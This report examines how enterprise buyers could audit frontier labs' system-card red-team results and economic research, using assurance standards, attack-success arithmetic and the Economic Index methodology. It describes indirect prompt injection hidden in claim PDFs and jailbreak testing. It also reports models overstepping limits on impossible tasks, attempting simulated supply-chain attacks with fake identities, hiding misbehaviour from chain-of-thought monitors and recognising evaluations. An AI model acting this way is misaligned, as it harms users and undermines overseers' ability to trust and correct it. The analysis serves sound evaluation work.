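# Can enterprise customers audit a frontier lab's red-team findings and economic research?

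## What labs publish, who relies on it, and what makes a claim auditable

Most companies that use a large AI model buy access to it from a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. An insurer, for example, might want a model to read claim files, summarise medical reports and suggest which claims to pay. Before it signs, its staff carry out vendor due diligence, the checks a buyer makes on a supplier before signing and during the contract. Its risk committee then approves or refuses the purchase. Besides the usual security paperwork, the committee may see two documents that do not come with ordinary software: a system card, in which the lab reports its own tests of the model, and a report on how AI affects jobs. The lab wrote both, and the committee has to decide how far to rely on them.

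### What the labs publish

Red teaming means trying to make a model fail or do harm to find its weaknesses and the limits of its capabilities. A red team might look for a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the model's safeguards, or give the model a practice network and see how far it can break in. Labs report much of this work in the system card, the document they publish with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers topics from biological weapons and cyberattacks to child safety, election integrity and the model's behaviour when it operates a computer by itself, few of which bear directly on insurance claims.

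Labs' economic research is more varied. The main product on Anthropic's *Economics* page is the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use AI tools across countries and sectors. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August AI agents were working six interactive hours for every hour employees worked, and that junior posts made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring. An insurer might find that suggestive for its own junior claims handlers, though the evidence comes from a single firm, which also builds the tool. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the US economy in 2030 and lets readers enter their own guesses about AI.

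In March 2026 Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute, which it said combines in one unit its Frontier Red Team, its Economic Research team and its Societal Impacts team, which studies how people use AI in practice. Co-founder Jack Clark heads the Institute, which began with around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. In a research agenda that May, Anthropic (2026) promised to release more detailed Economic Index data more often, and to share more about how AI has sped up its own work.

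The Institute's main attraction is its access to information that, in Anthropic's words, "only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". This access helps its research but makes the results harder to check, because the more exclusive the data, the less outsiders have to compare the results with. Red-team research is also often about something other than the product a buyer is considering. Anthropic lists among its red team's recent posts a study of GLM-5.3, another developer's model, and a project that used Claude to prove security properties of open-source software.

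Other labs publish similar material. OpenAI issues system cards, and in 2025 it released GDPval, a test of models on work tasks from dozens of occupations, and a study of how people use ChatGPT. Google DeepMind issues model cards and reports under its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks, and has published research on economies of AI agents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compared the safety policies of developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with four categories of risk, and found that the policies fully covered only information security. They partly covered misuse, unintended behaviour and social effects such as emotional dependence.

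### Publishing, evaluating, certifying and auditing

Buyers and sellers tend to say "audited" when they mean something weaker. A system card is a lab's own account of its own tests. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is also a self-assessment. In its foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that the company has made significant progress toward its charter, "but I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

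Outsiders as well as the lab can evaluate a model, which means measuring what it does. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2's ability to carry out AI research before the model's release. METR worked under an unpaid agreement, with API access to the model and some information from Anthropic. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, and signed off on the final version. To its credit, METR discloses all of this at the top of the page. But METR evaluated only one set of capabilities and gave no opinion on whether the rest of the system card is accurate.

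A certifier checks an organisation or product against a published standard and issues a certificate if it passes. For instance, a company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 for how it manages AI. That certificate covers the management system and is not evidence for any particular red-team result.

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. They reserve "frontier AI auditing" for work by third parties with deep access to non-public information, and wrote that as of December 2025 this did not yet exist in the full sense. The assurance an audit produces is an independent assessor's conclusion about someone else's claim, stated along with the assessor's degree of confidence.

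### What accountants mean by assurance

That definition comes from accountancy, where outsiders have long had to rely on what companies write about themselves. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the profession's international standards. Its *International Framework for Assurance Engagements*, still in the board's *2023-2024 Handbook*, lists five elements of an assurance engagement: a three-party relationship, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report.

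The parties are a responsible party (here the lab), an assessor, and the readers who will use the report (here the insurer). *The five elements*, a guide from the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales (ICAEW), stresses that at least one reader must be someone other than the responsible party. The subject matter is whatever the assessor examines, and the criteria are the benchmarks for measuring it. Different criteria can produce different results for the same subject matter. In the IAASB's example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints it resolves and another by repeat purchases. Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, which rules out vague descriptions of expectations.

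An assessor can generally put more trust in evidence from outside the company than in evidence from inside it, more in direct observation than in answers to questions, and more in records made at the time than in later recollections.

The assessor then reports a conclusion at one of two levels of confidence. For reasonable assurance, the higher level, the assessor does enough work to state a positive opinion, such as that the company has complied with a given law in all material respects. Limited assurance involves less work, and the assessor states the conclusion negatively, saying that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the company has not complied. Under the IAASB's rules, an assessor who cannot get the evidence for reasonable assurance, for example because a lab will not open its files, may not switch to limited assurance for that reason. If one of the parties withholds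 necessary evidence, the assessor cannot give an unqualified conclusion at either level.

Carried over to a lab's research, these elements become five conditions for auditability:

1. The claim is precise and concerns an identified model or dataset. Otherwise two assessors could examine different things and both be right.
2. The lab states its criteria in advance. Accountants judge whether criteria are suitable before they accept the work, and a lab that chooses its pass mark after seeing the scores can always pass.
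3. The lab has preserved the evidence, meaning the prompts, transcripts, scoring rules and data behind the published figure.
4. An independent and competent assessor has access to that evidence. Independence includes the appearance of independence, and competence may mean bringing in specialists.
5. The buyer may see the report and rely on it. These are separate permissions. An assessor can restrict a report to named readers, and even without a restriction the assessor may owe a given reader no legal duty.

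### An easy claim and a hard one

"Data are encrypted at rest" means that someone who steals the disk cannot read the data without a key. The lab can name the systems that store the insurer's claim files, the encryption method and the people who control the keys. An assessor can inspect the configuration settings and logs directly and judge them against established criteria. The buyer can receive the conclusion in a SOC 2 report, an accountant's report on a service company's controls. However, encryption at rest does not protect a file while the model is processing it, and an assessor's conclusion about a process does not extend past the end of the period examined.

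The claim "the model resists misuse" is ambiguous because "the model" can refer to different products, safeguard settings or versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos is only for organisations that Anthropic has approved. A finding about one may not hold for the other. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, it left off the additional safeguards it applies in production, and the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of those compared. That result is useful, but it doesn't measure the model with the safeguards customers get. The version tested may also differ from the one released. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from September 23, nearly seven weeks before the launch, and concern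 a snapshot that a later METR report labels "Model 3 Early".

The term "misuse" is no more precise. In tests with extended conversations, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 had improved on biological weapons but had gotten worse on surveillance and influence operations, so a single verdict on misuse would hide both changes.

Anthropic comes closer to a checkable statement when it writes, of Opus 5.5, "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak." Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 contains almost the same sentence. The statement has the form of limited assurance, except that Anthropic is also responsible for the model. To evaluate it, an assessor would need the transcripts and would need to know what counts as critical, who searched, for how long and with what access. Outsiders seldom get this information, and Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party evaluators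 have only the access that ordinary users have. Fuller access would help a great deal, but it would not settle whether a critical jailbreak exists, because attackers adapt, a lab can change a filter setting after the test, and a poor search can miss a jailbreak.

A narrower claim could meet all five conditions. For example, a lab might state that a named team spent 500 hours attacking Fable 5.2, as sold on a given date, and that no attempt crossed a threshold the lab had set beforehand. An assessor could check this against the records. The insurer would still have to judge, with its own staff and claimants in mind, whether this result amounts to resisting misuse.

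The jobs report also makes some claims that are easier to audit than others. The six-to-one ratio that Wilmers and colleagues report describes the past, and an assessor with the logs and a definition of an "agent hour" could recompute it. Forecasts are harder to audit. The IAASB accepts them as a subject matter but expects the evidence for them to be less objective. For a scenario of 2030, an assessor could confirm that the model follows from its stated assumptions, but this would not confirm the scenario itself.

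### Who would do the checking

Whether customers can "audit" a lab's findings depends on who does the work. If the insurer does it as the buyer, its staff can run the model on old insurance claims, read the system card and question the lab. This is due diligence, and it can work well for showing that one of the lab's claims fails in the insurer's own setting, but without non-public evidence it can rarely show that a general claim is true.

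Many buyers can share one assessment if an independent party carries it out. Brundage and colleagues argue that this would make due diligence cheaper, especially for firms with little AI expertise. Insurers have another reason to want such assessments, because they also have to price their customers' AI risks, which some currently exclude from cover. Under the proposal, boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, while buyers and other outsiders might get a summary or a redacted version. Financial audits work similarly, in that investors read the auditor's opinion but don't see the working papers.

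Governments may be the only outsiders with access to the evidence for some claims. Labs hold back details of how someone might use a model to build chemical or biological weapons, because publishing them could help an attacker. Government bodies in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do most of the auditing, and prefer private auditors under public supervision. An insurer buying a model benefits if a government has tested it, but an insurer that cannot read the findings can tell its risk committee only that a test took place.

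## How red-team findings are produced and what the published version leaves out

An insurer's claims model has to read documents from strangers. A claimant could hide instructions in a PDF, in white text, to approve the claim or send other customers' files to an outside address. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in something the model will read instead of prompting it directly. For the insurer, resistance to such attacks may matter more than anything else in the system card.

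OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems. Gray Swan tested the model against a set of 1,810 attacks, and OpenAI reports an estimated success rate of 8.5% across 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. To audit the 8.5% figure, an assessor would have to retrace the decisions behind it, from the choice of threat to the wording on the launch page.

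### The threat and the threshold

A threat model describes who might attack, what they want and how they would do it. In Gray Swan's test, the attacker controls some of the content that an AI agent reads, and wants the agent to steal or destroy data, compromise a system or make an unauthorised payment. The scenarios involve coding, software tools and operating a computer. OpenAI publishes these categories, which are enough to show that the test is relevant to an insurer. An auditor would also need the scenarios themselves, because stealing a password from a code repository is a different task from stealing a medical report from a claim file.

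For the most severe risks, a lab also sets a threshold at which it must add safeguards or hold the model back. The threat models behind these thresholds rest heavily on judgement. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind looked for ways the model could help someone cause mass harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. It drew on published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff, and called the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain". An auditor could confirm that Google DeepMind followed this procedure, but there is too little history to check the estimates against.

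Thresholds defined in words leave a lot of room for interpretation. Anthropic's lower biological and chemical threshold, CB-1, covers models that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. The higher threshold, CB-2, covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz 2026), a blogger's review of Anthropic's November system card, quotes results from an exercise in which people worked on difficult scientific tasks with Mythos 5.2. In the scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but asks what score would have met that threshold. An auditor would have no cutoff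 to compare the score with, so the exercise does not meet the second condition for auditability, that criteria be stated in advance.

A numerical threshold doesn't entirely solve this. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards on running online influence campaigns, and it scored in the range associated with Anthropic's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have hit its ceiling and the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sensible, but Anthropic knew before the test that the targets were simulated, so an auditor would ask whether it had decided beforehand to discount a high score. The auditor would also need dated copies of the policy, because thresholds can change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel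 biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report.

### Which model, with which protections

Labs save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. Gray Swan's 8.5% comes from what OpenAI calls a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint". That phrase doesn't specify which checkpoint it was or whether customers received the same one. An auditor would want an identifier that links the test logs to the product on sale.

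Anthropic is clearer on this point. Its results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 come from the final snapshots unless it notes otherwise, and each section names the model tested. But such labels can be wrong. Two days after publishing the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected charts in three sections that had "Mythos" in place of "Fable".

OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. So an insurer that approved GPT-5.6 Sol at launch can't assume that a Sol figure in the Astra card describes the version it approved.

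Safeguards make a larger difference. OpenAI ran its own jailbreak tests on Astra without the filters and other protections it uses in production, while Gray Swan's test had safeguards on, so the two sets of results are for different systems.

In Anthropic's tests of extended conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time through the API with no system prompt (standing instructions). On claude.ai, where Anthropic supplies a system prompt, it responded appropriately 94% of the time. Businesses use the API to build their own tools, so an insurer building one to correspond with injured or bereaved claimants would probably start from the 60% figure. Anthropic encourages API developers to add comparable safeguards.

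Some scores measure more than one model. Anthropic's prompt-injection tests of Fable 5.1 include the product's filter, which can pass a suspicious request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer instead. This is a fair test of the product, but if Anthropic later changes the fallback model, the score will no longer describe what customers have. An auditor would need the routing logs to separate the two models' contributions.

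Buyers can also easily overlook the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. In its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, to reflect the vast majority of use, and capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. Both choices make sense, but a buyer that runs the model at high effort on complicated medical files is using a setting those safety tests did not cover.

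### Attackers and their effort

Gray Swan took its 1,810 attacks from "arenas" dated to the first quarter and April of 2026, before Astra came out in September. The advantage of a fixed set is that every model faces the same attacks, but the attacks can't adapt to a new model's weaknesses.

The origin of the attacks also affects comparisons between models. For one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI had attacker models, such as one it calls GPT-Red, write prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that the earlier models did worse as a result. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which helps to show that Astra hadn't just learned to resist one attacker. Astra may have improved, but the test probably exaggerates by how much, because all the prompts were aimed at its predecessors.

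OpenAI also used attackers that read the model's answers and adjust their attacks over several turns. The model passes this test only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n* attempts. This is closer to what an insurer faces, since an attacker can submit as many claims as they like.

An auditor would also need a record of the attackers' effort. For the Gray Swan test, OpenAI gives the number of attacks and attempts but not the hours or computing power spent devising them. An attack that a contestant refined for a week would count the same as one that a script generated in a second.

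### Deciding what counts as a success

After an attack, a person or a program has to decide whether it worked. This can be simple for data theft, since testers can check whether the file left the simulated computer. Jailbreaks require more judgement. In its multi-turn test, OpenAI scores an answer by whether it could meaningfully help someone carry out the harmful request, and two experts might well disagree about that.

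SecurityWeek writes that when an outside researcher reported a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic may have been right on both counts, but it was judging its own product, and an outsider would need the outputs and the usage logs to check.

Grading errors matter more as failures become rare. In OpenAI's internal tests of indirect prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23%, leaving a failure rate of 0.21%. If the grader wrongly marked two in every thousand harmless responses as failures, those errors would account for nearly all of the reported failures. If it missed half of the real failures, the true rate would be twice as high. An auditor could measure these errors by having people regrade a random sample of the transcripts,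 if OpenAI has kept them.

The grader's evidence can also get worse from one model to the next. OpenAI simulated using Astra as a coding agent inside the company and found about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than with Sol. It identified misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. But OpenAI also reports in the card that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. Flags could therefore have fallen partly because Astra's chain of thought revealed less of its misbehaviour. OpenAI's other tests, several of which score the model's actions, also favour Astra, so the improvement is probably at least partly real, but 53% is not a reliable measure of its size.

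Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts but gave little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is either the share of attacks that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds within a stated number of attempts. The two figures can differ widely. Suppose testers attack 100 scenarios ten times each and succeed exactly once in 30 of them. The success rate is 3% if they count attacks and 30% if they count scenarios. The 30% figure is the relevant one for an insurer if a fraudster can send it ten documents and needs only one to work.

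The number of attempts matters just as much. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, VentureBeat reports success rates in coding environments of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. A security team that saw only the 4.7% might try to estimate the other rates by assuming that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would then be 1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ, or about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

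The reported figures are lower, especially at a hundred attempts, so the attempts can't have been independent draws with a single success rate. Most likely, some scenarios are much harder to break than others. If 37% of scenarios never break and each attempt on the rest succeeds 7.5% of the time, the average success rate is 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, almost exactly what VentureBeat reports. Other mixtures would fit too, and the averages aren't enough to distinguish them. If this one is right, no particular system has a 63% risk, because an attacker who made a hundred attempts would almost always get into some systems and never into others. An auditor would need the results for each scenario to find out which kind of system the insurer has.

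VentureBeat may also have mislabeled the three figures. It says they measure attacks on coding, but later in the same article gives 4.7% as Opus 4.5's score on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, where GPT-5.1 scored 21.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 12.5%. The whole series more likely comes from that benchmark, because VentureBeat describes Anthropic's own attack campaigns as running to 200 attempts and this series stops at 100. A risk committee that copied the figures into a memo about coding agents would probably be citing the wrong test.

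Later figures are no easier to compare. The table adds results that VentureBeat took from the Opus 4.6 system card and some that Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, took from the Fable 5 card.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, safeguards off | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards off | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
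| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards off | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding, tools and computer use | 15 per scenario | 27.0% | OpenAI |
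| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tools and computer use, safeguards on | 15 per scenario | 8.5% | OpenAI |

Fable 5 scored 0.41% and Astra scored 8.5%, but the attacks, the settings and the number of attempts all differed, so the table doesn't show that Fable 5 is about twenty times as hard to attack. The coding figures are odd even among Anthropic's own models. Opus 4.6 scored 0%, while the newer Opus 4.8 scored 2.09%. Opus 4.8 may have been worse, or Anthropic may have made the test harder in between.

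The 0.41% is also ambiguous. If it is the share of scenarios that attackers broke within 200 attempts, Fable 5 is very resistant. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, and all scenarios were equally hard, attackers would have broken about 56% of the scenarios within 200 attempts.

A low attack success rate can still mean many successful attacks. In a challenge that Gray Swan ran with Britain's AI Security Institute, according to VentureBeat, attackers made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and broke every one, with success rates between 1.47% and 6.49%. If the attempts were spread evenly across the models, about 1,200 succeeded against the model with the lowest rate.

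Small samples are another problem, though Anthropic does publish margins of error. For its election test, it also reports that it used 300 harmful prompts. The score was 99.67%, plus or minus 0.66 points, which is about the width of an ordinary 95% interval for 300 prompts. By the same arithmetic, the 60% score for API conversations about self-harm, with its margin of 14 points, implies only about 47 separate conversations. The gap between 60% and 94% is too large to be chance, but the gap between Fable 5.1 at 60% and Fable 5 at 58% could easily be chance.

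### From results to publication

Launch announcements include only a selection of the results. OpenAI's launch page for Astra reports a test of whether a model oversteps its limits when given a very hard or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. The system card gives a figure of 55.4% for Sol, at maximum reasoning effort, on what appears to be the same test. Different effort settings probably explain the gap, so a buyer who quotes either number needs to quote the setting too.

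The selection can also favor the lab. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post on the security company's blog, points out that the launch announcement omits independent findings that OpenAI published in the system card. In those tests, Astra attempted simulated attacks on the volunteers who maintain open-source software and created fake identities. A procurement officer who read only the announcement would have seen the 0% figure but not these findings.

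Cards also change after publication. On September 22, nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised its scores on HealthBench, a test of health answers, because it had misconfigured the original runs. It had already removed a chart from the section on models that reason about how they will be graded, to reduce confusion, it said, and it later added Astra's results on newer versions of the alignment tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says that Google may update its cards as it revises a model. Corrections are a good sign, and a dated change log like OpenAI's is much better than a silent edit. But an insurer should save the version it relied on, since the card may have changed by the time anyone audits the purchase.

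Labs have sometimes published late or not at all. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google committed to disclosing its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. Fortune (2025) reported that Google then released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson promised one on April 2, 2025, but it had not appeared a week later. When Google did publish the card, Fortune reported, an AI governance expert called it "meager". OpenAI offered GPT-4.1 to customers without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

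### One risk in three labs' reports

The labs now publish far more, but not in a form that is easy to compare. Cybersecurity is a good test case because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all cover it at length.

OpenAI reports that Astra meets its "Critical" capability threshold. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it has released, and supports this with scores on four benchmarks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against Google's critical capability levels, with separate sections on threat models and on elicitation, meaning how the testers tried to draw out the model's full abilities. OpenAI and Google use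 "critical" on different scales, so a buyer can't use the word to rank their models.

The labs also measure the strength of their safeguards differently. OpenAI tested Astra without production safeguards and reports the share of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks that the model refused, with 95% confidence intervals. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with filters and summarises the results by saying it found no critical-severity jailbreak. Google distinguishes coverage, meaning the kinds of request its safeguards are meant to catch, from adversarial robustness, and explains how it rates the severity of a jailbreak. An insurer that asked all three labs how hard it is to turn their model into a hacking tool couldn't compare the answers on one scale.

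Labs can use the same benchmark to measure different things. Anthropic used ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, to measure capability. OpenAI also used it, but for the test that gave Sol its 55.4%, it picked some of the hardest exercises and planted honeypots, easier targets that the model was supposed to leave alone, to see whether it would cheat. Astra never attacked a honeypot and solved 1.3% of the exercises legitimately. Anyone who took that 1.3% for Astra's ExploitGym score would badly underestimate the model.

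Length is also a poor guide to quality. VentureBeat treats the 153-page length of Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 as a sign of what the company chose to test and disclose. By June 2026, Anthropic's card for Fable 5 had reached 319 pages, with the prompt-injection figure on page 95. Google DeepMind puts summaries in its model cards and full results in its safety reports. This helps busy readers, but a buyer who keeps only the model card won't have the full results.

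The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan, Klyman and other researchers outside the labs, scored 13 companies out of 100 for disclosure. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before, but the two figures are not fully comparable because the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index also covers matters such as training data and computing power, so a company could score well without making its red-team results checkable.

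McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts before proposing STREAM in 2025 as a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It is narrower and closer to what an auditor needs. Labs that follow it explain how a test relates to a threat, how they built and scored the test, how hard they tried to elicit the model's abilities, and how people perform on the same tasks. Most of this would carry over easily to tests for prompt injection.

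### What labs have good reason to withhold

Labs have legitimate reasons not to publish everything. A transcript in which a model explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous is dangerous to release. A working jailbreak helps attackers until the lab blocks it, and may still work on other labs' models afterwards. Details of a filter's settings would show attackers how to avoid triggering it. Attack tools such as GPT-Red cost money to build, and a competitor could copy them.

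Publishing test problems can also spoil the test, because a later model may be trained on them and score well by remembering the answers. Keeping the problems private avoids this, but then outsiders can't rerun the test or see how much a few odd items affect the score. In a set of 20, each item would be worth five percentage points.

These are all reasons to withhold prompts, transcripts, filter settings and live test items, but they apply much less to a description of the method. Anthropic can disclose that it tested a version of its model without safeguards, and OpenAI can disclose that its attackers adapt over several turns, without teaching anyone to do the same. Some details of a method are sensitive, such as the coaching that gets a model to help with a biological protocol. A lab could still report how long its experts spent on that coaching and whether more time would have raised the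 score.

Sample sizes are even safer to publish, and labs already do so. Anthropic published the number of participants, the feasibility scores and the time estimates for its biology exercise, which is about as sensitive as this research gets. OpenAI published its counts of 1,810 attacks and 15 attempts. It is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing that a test involved 47 conversations rather than 470, but this helps a buyer a good deal because 47 conversations are too few to support most comparisons between models.

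Readers most need to know the number of attempts when none succeeded. If testers make 200 independent attempts and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 20 failed attempts, it could be as high as about 14%. A lab could report "We found no critical jailbreak" after either search, or after a much larger one. OpenAI similarly warns that a result of zero on its honeypot test does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

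A better objection to publishing negative results in full is that attackers could use a complete list of the attacks a lab tried to work out what it didn't try. A lab could address this by grouping the attempts into broad categories and reporting the effort spent on each. Commercial embarrassment is a weaker objection, but it may explain more omissions than security does, since competitors' sales teams can use the poor results a lab publishes.

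When a lab can't publish some material, it can at least mark where it was removed. Anthropic released its August risk report in redacted form, with a section on the scope of the redactions. A reader who knows that a missing passage contains a biological protocol can judge whether the conclusion depends on it, and an independent reviewer with access to the full text can check that the description of the missing passage is accurate.

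## How labs' economic research is produced and which parts outsiders can check

A lab's economic research relies mostly on its users' conversations, which it can't publish without exposing those users. An insurer might still want the results. Before it gives a model to its claims handlers, its risk committee might ask how much of a claims handler's work people already do with AI, and whether firms that adopted AI early now hire fewer juniors. The Anthropic Economic Index offers an answer to the first question. Anthropic starts with a sample of conversations and ends with a table of occupations, and outsiders can repeat the later steps much better than the early ones.

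### From conversations to a table of occupations

For the first Index paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) sampled a million conversations from Free and Pro accounts during one week in December 2024, leaving out all business customers. By the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) was also sampling its API, again for a single week. Coursework had fallen from 19% to 12% of conversations in the consumer app since November, which Anthropic attributes partly to students' winter holidays.

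For the latest (June) edition, Anthropic (2026) switched to sampling some conversations every day. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, so a sample from that week alone would have greatly overstated how much people use Claude for tax. The API figures still cover only traffic that goes directly through Anthropic, so an insurer that buys Claude through a cloud provider is probably missing from the data.

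Claude then reads the conversations through a system called Clio, which shows Anthropic's researchers totals instead of individual chats. In the first paper, a small Claude model started by judging whether each conversation might "possibly involve an occupational task". That wording is broad, and by the researchers' own count, 23% of the conversations that passed this screen were not work. For example, a conversation about planning one's own diet counts towards the work of dietitians.

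Claude then matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. O*NET has nearly 20,000 tasks, too many to put in one prompt, so the researchers had Claude sort them into 474 groups and then into 12 larger ones. For each conversation, Claude picks one of the 12, then a group within it, then a task. Many tasks belong to several occupations, and the researchers divide each task's conversation count equally among them. If 90 conversations match a task that claims adjusters share with two other occupations, each occupation gets 30, regardless of who had the conversations.

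Before publishing, Anthropic drops any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. It posts the remaining totals on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* (2025) repository also includes a file of occupation codes and data on clusters of similar requests. Some files in later releases have "raw" in their names, but they also contain totals.

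| Step | What an outsider can repeat | What depends on Anthropic's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Nothing beyond reading the dates and products covered | Which conversations Anthropic drew |
| Screening and classification | Running the published prompts on other chats | The label on each Claude conversation |
| Matching to O*NET tasks | Rebuilding the task groups and testing the method on other chats | Whether a given conversation got the right task |
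| Adding up by occupation | Recomputing occupation shares from task totals | Tasks below the privacy minimum |
| Published findings | Recomputing shares, rankings and changes between releases | Results that need individual conversations, hours of the day or survey answers linked to usage |

The last row matters more with each edition, because Anthropic's most interesting findings increasingly come from data it can't release. The June report charts what people ask hour by hour (recipe requests peak at 6 p.m.), but Anthropic shares the data only by month, so outsiders can't recover the hourly pattern.

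In the March edition, Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same task, and about 4 when it also controlled for the model, type of use and country. Outsiders can't rerun the comparison because it uses individual conversations, and "success" is Claude's own assessment of how the conversation went. Experienced users may get better work out of Claude, or they may write in ways that Claude classifies as satisfaction. The sample also excludes everyone who tried Claude, got poor results and left. These limits matter to a customer such as an insurer, which might take the finding as a reason to train its staff early.

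Much of the Index now uses this kind of measure. In January, Anthropic (2026) introduced a set of "economic primitives", including task complexity and how much autonomy the user gives Claude. It produces them by asking Claude questions about transcripts. An outsider could ask Claude the same questions about other transcripts, but that would test only the questions and not the published answers.

Some headline figures need careful reading even when the data behind them are public. Handa and colleagues found that about 36% of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks, and by March 2026 the figure was 49%. The newer figure is cumulative. It still counts tasks that appeared in any earlier sample, so it cannot fall even if people stop using Claude for those tasks.

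### Rebuilding the Index with public chats

In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) tried the whole procedure on data anyone can download. They used WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who let researchers keep their chats in exchange for free access. An open model classified 47% of about 1.7 million unique English conversations as relevant to work. The team then matched each of these to up to three O*NET tasks, and published their code.

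Somerstep and colleagues' results broadly matched Anthropic's. People used AI heavily for programming, business and finance, the arts and some sciences, and surprisingly little for legal work. But the arts ranked first in their index, while computing ranked first in Anthropic's. They also found that 0.4% of occupations used AI for at least three quarters of their tasks, far below the estimate of about 4% by Handa and colleagues.

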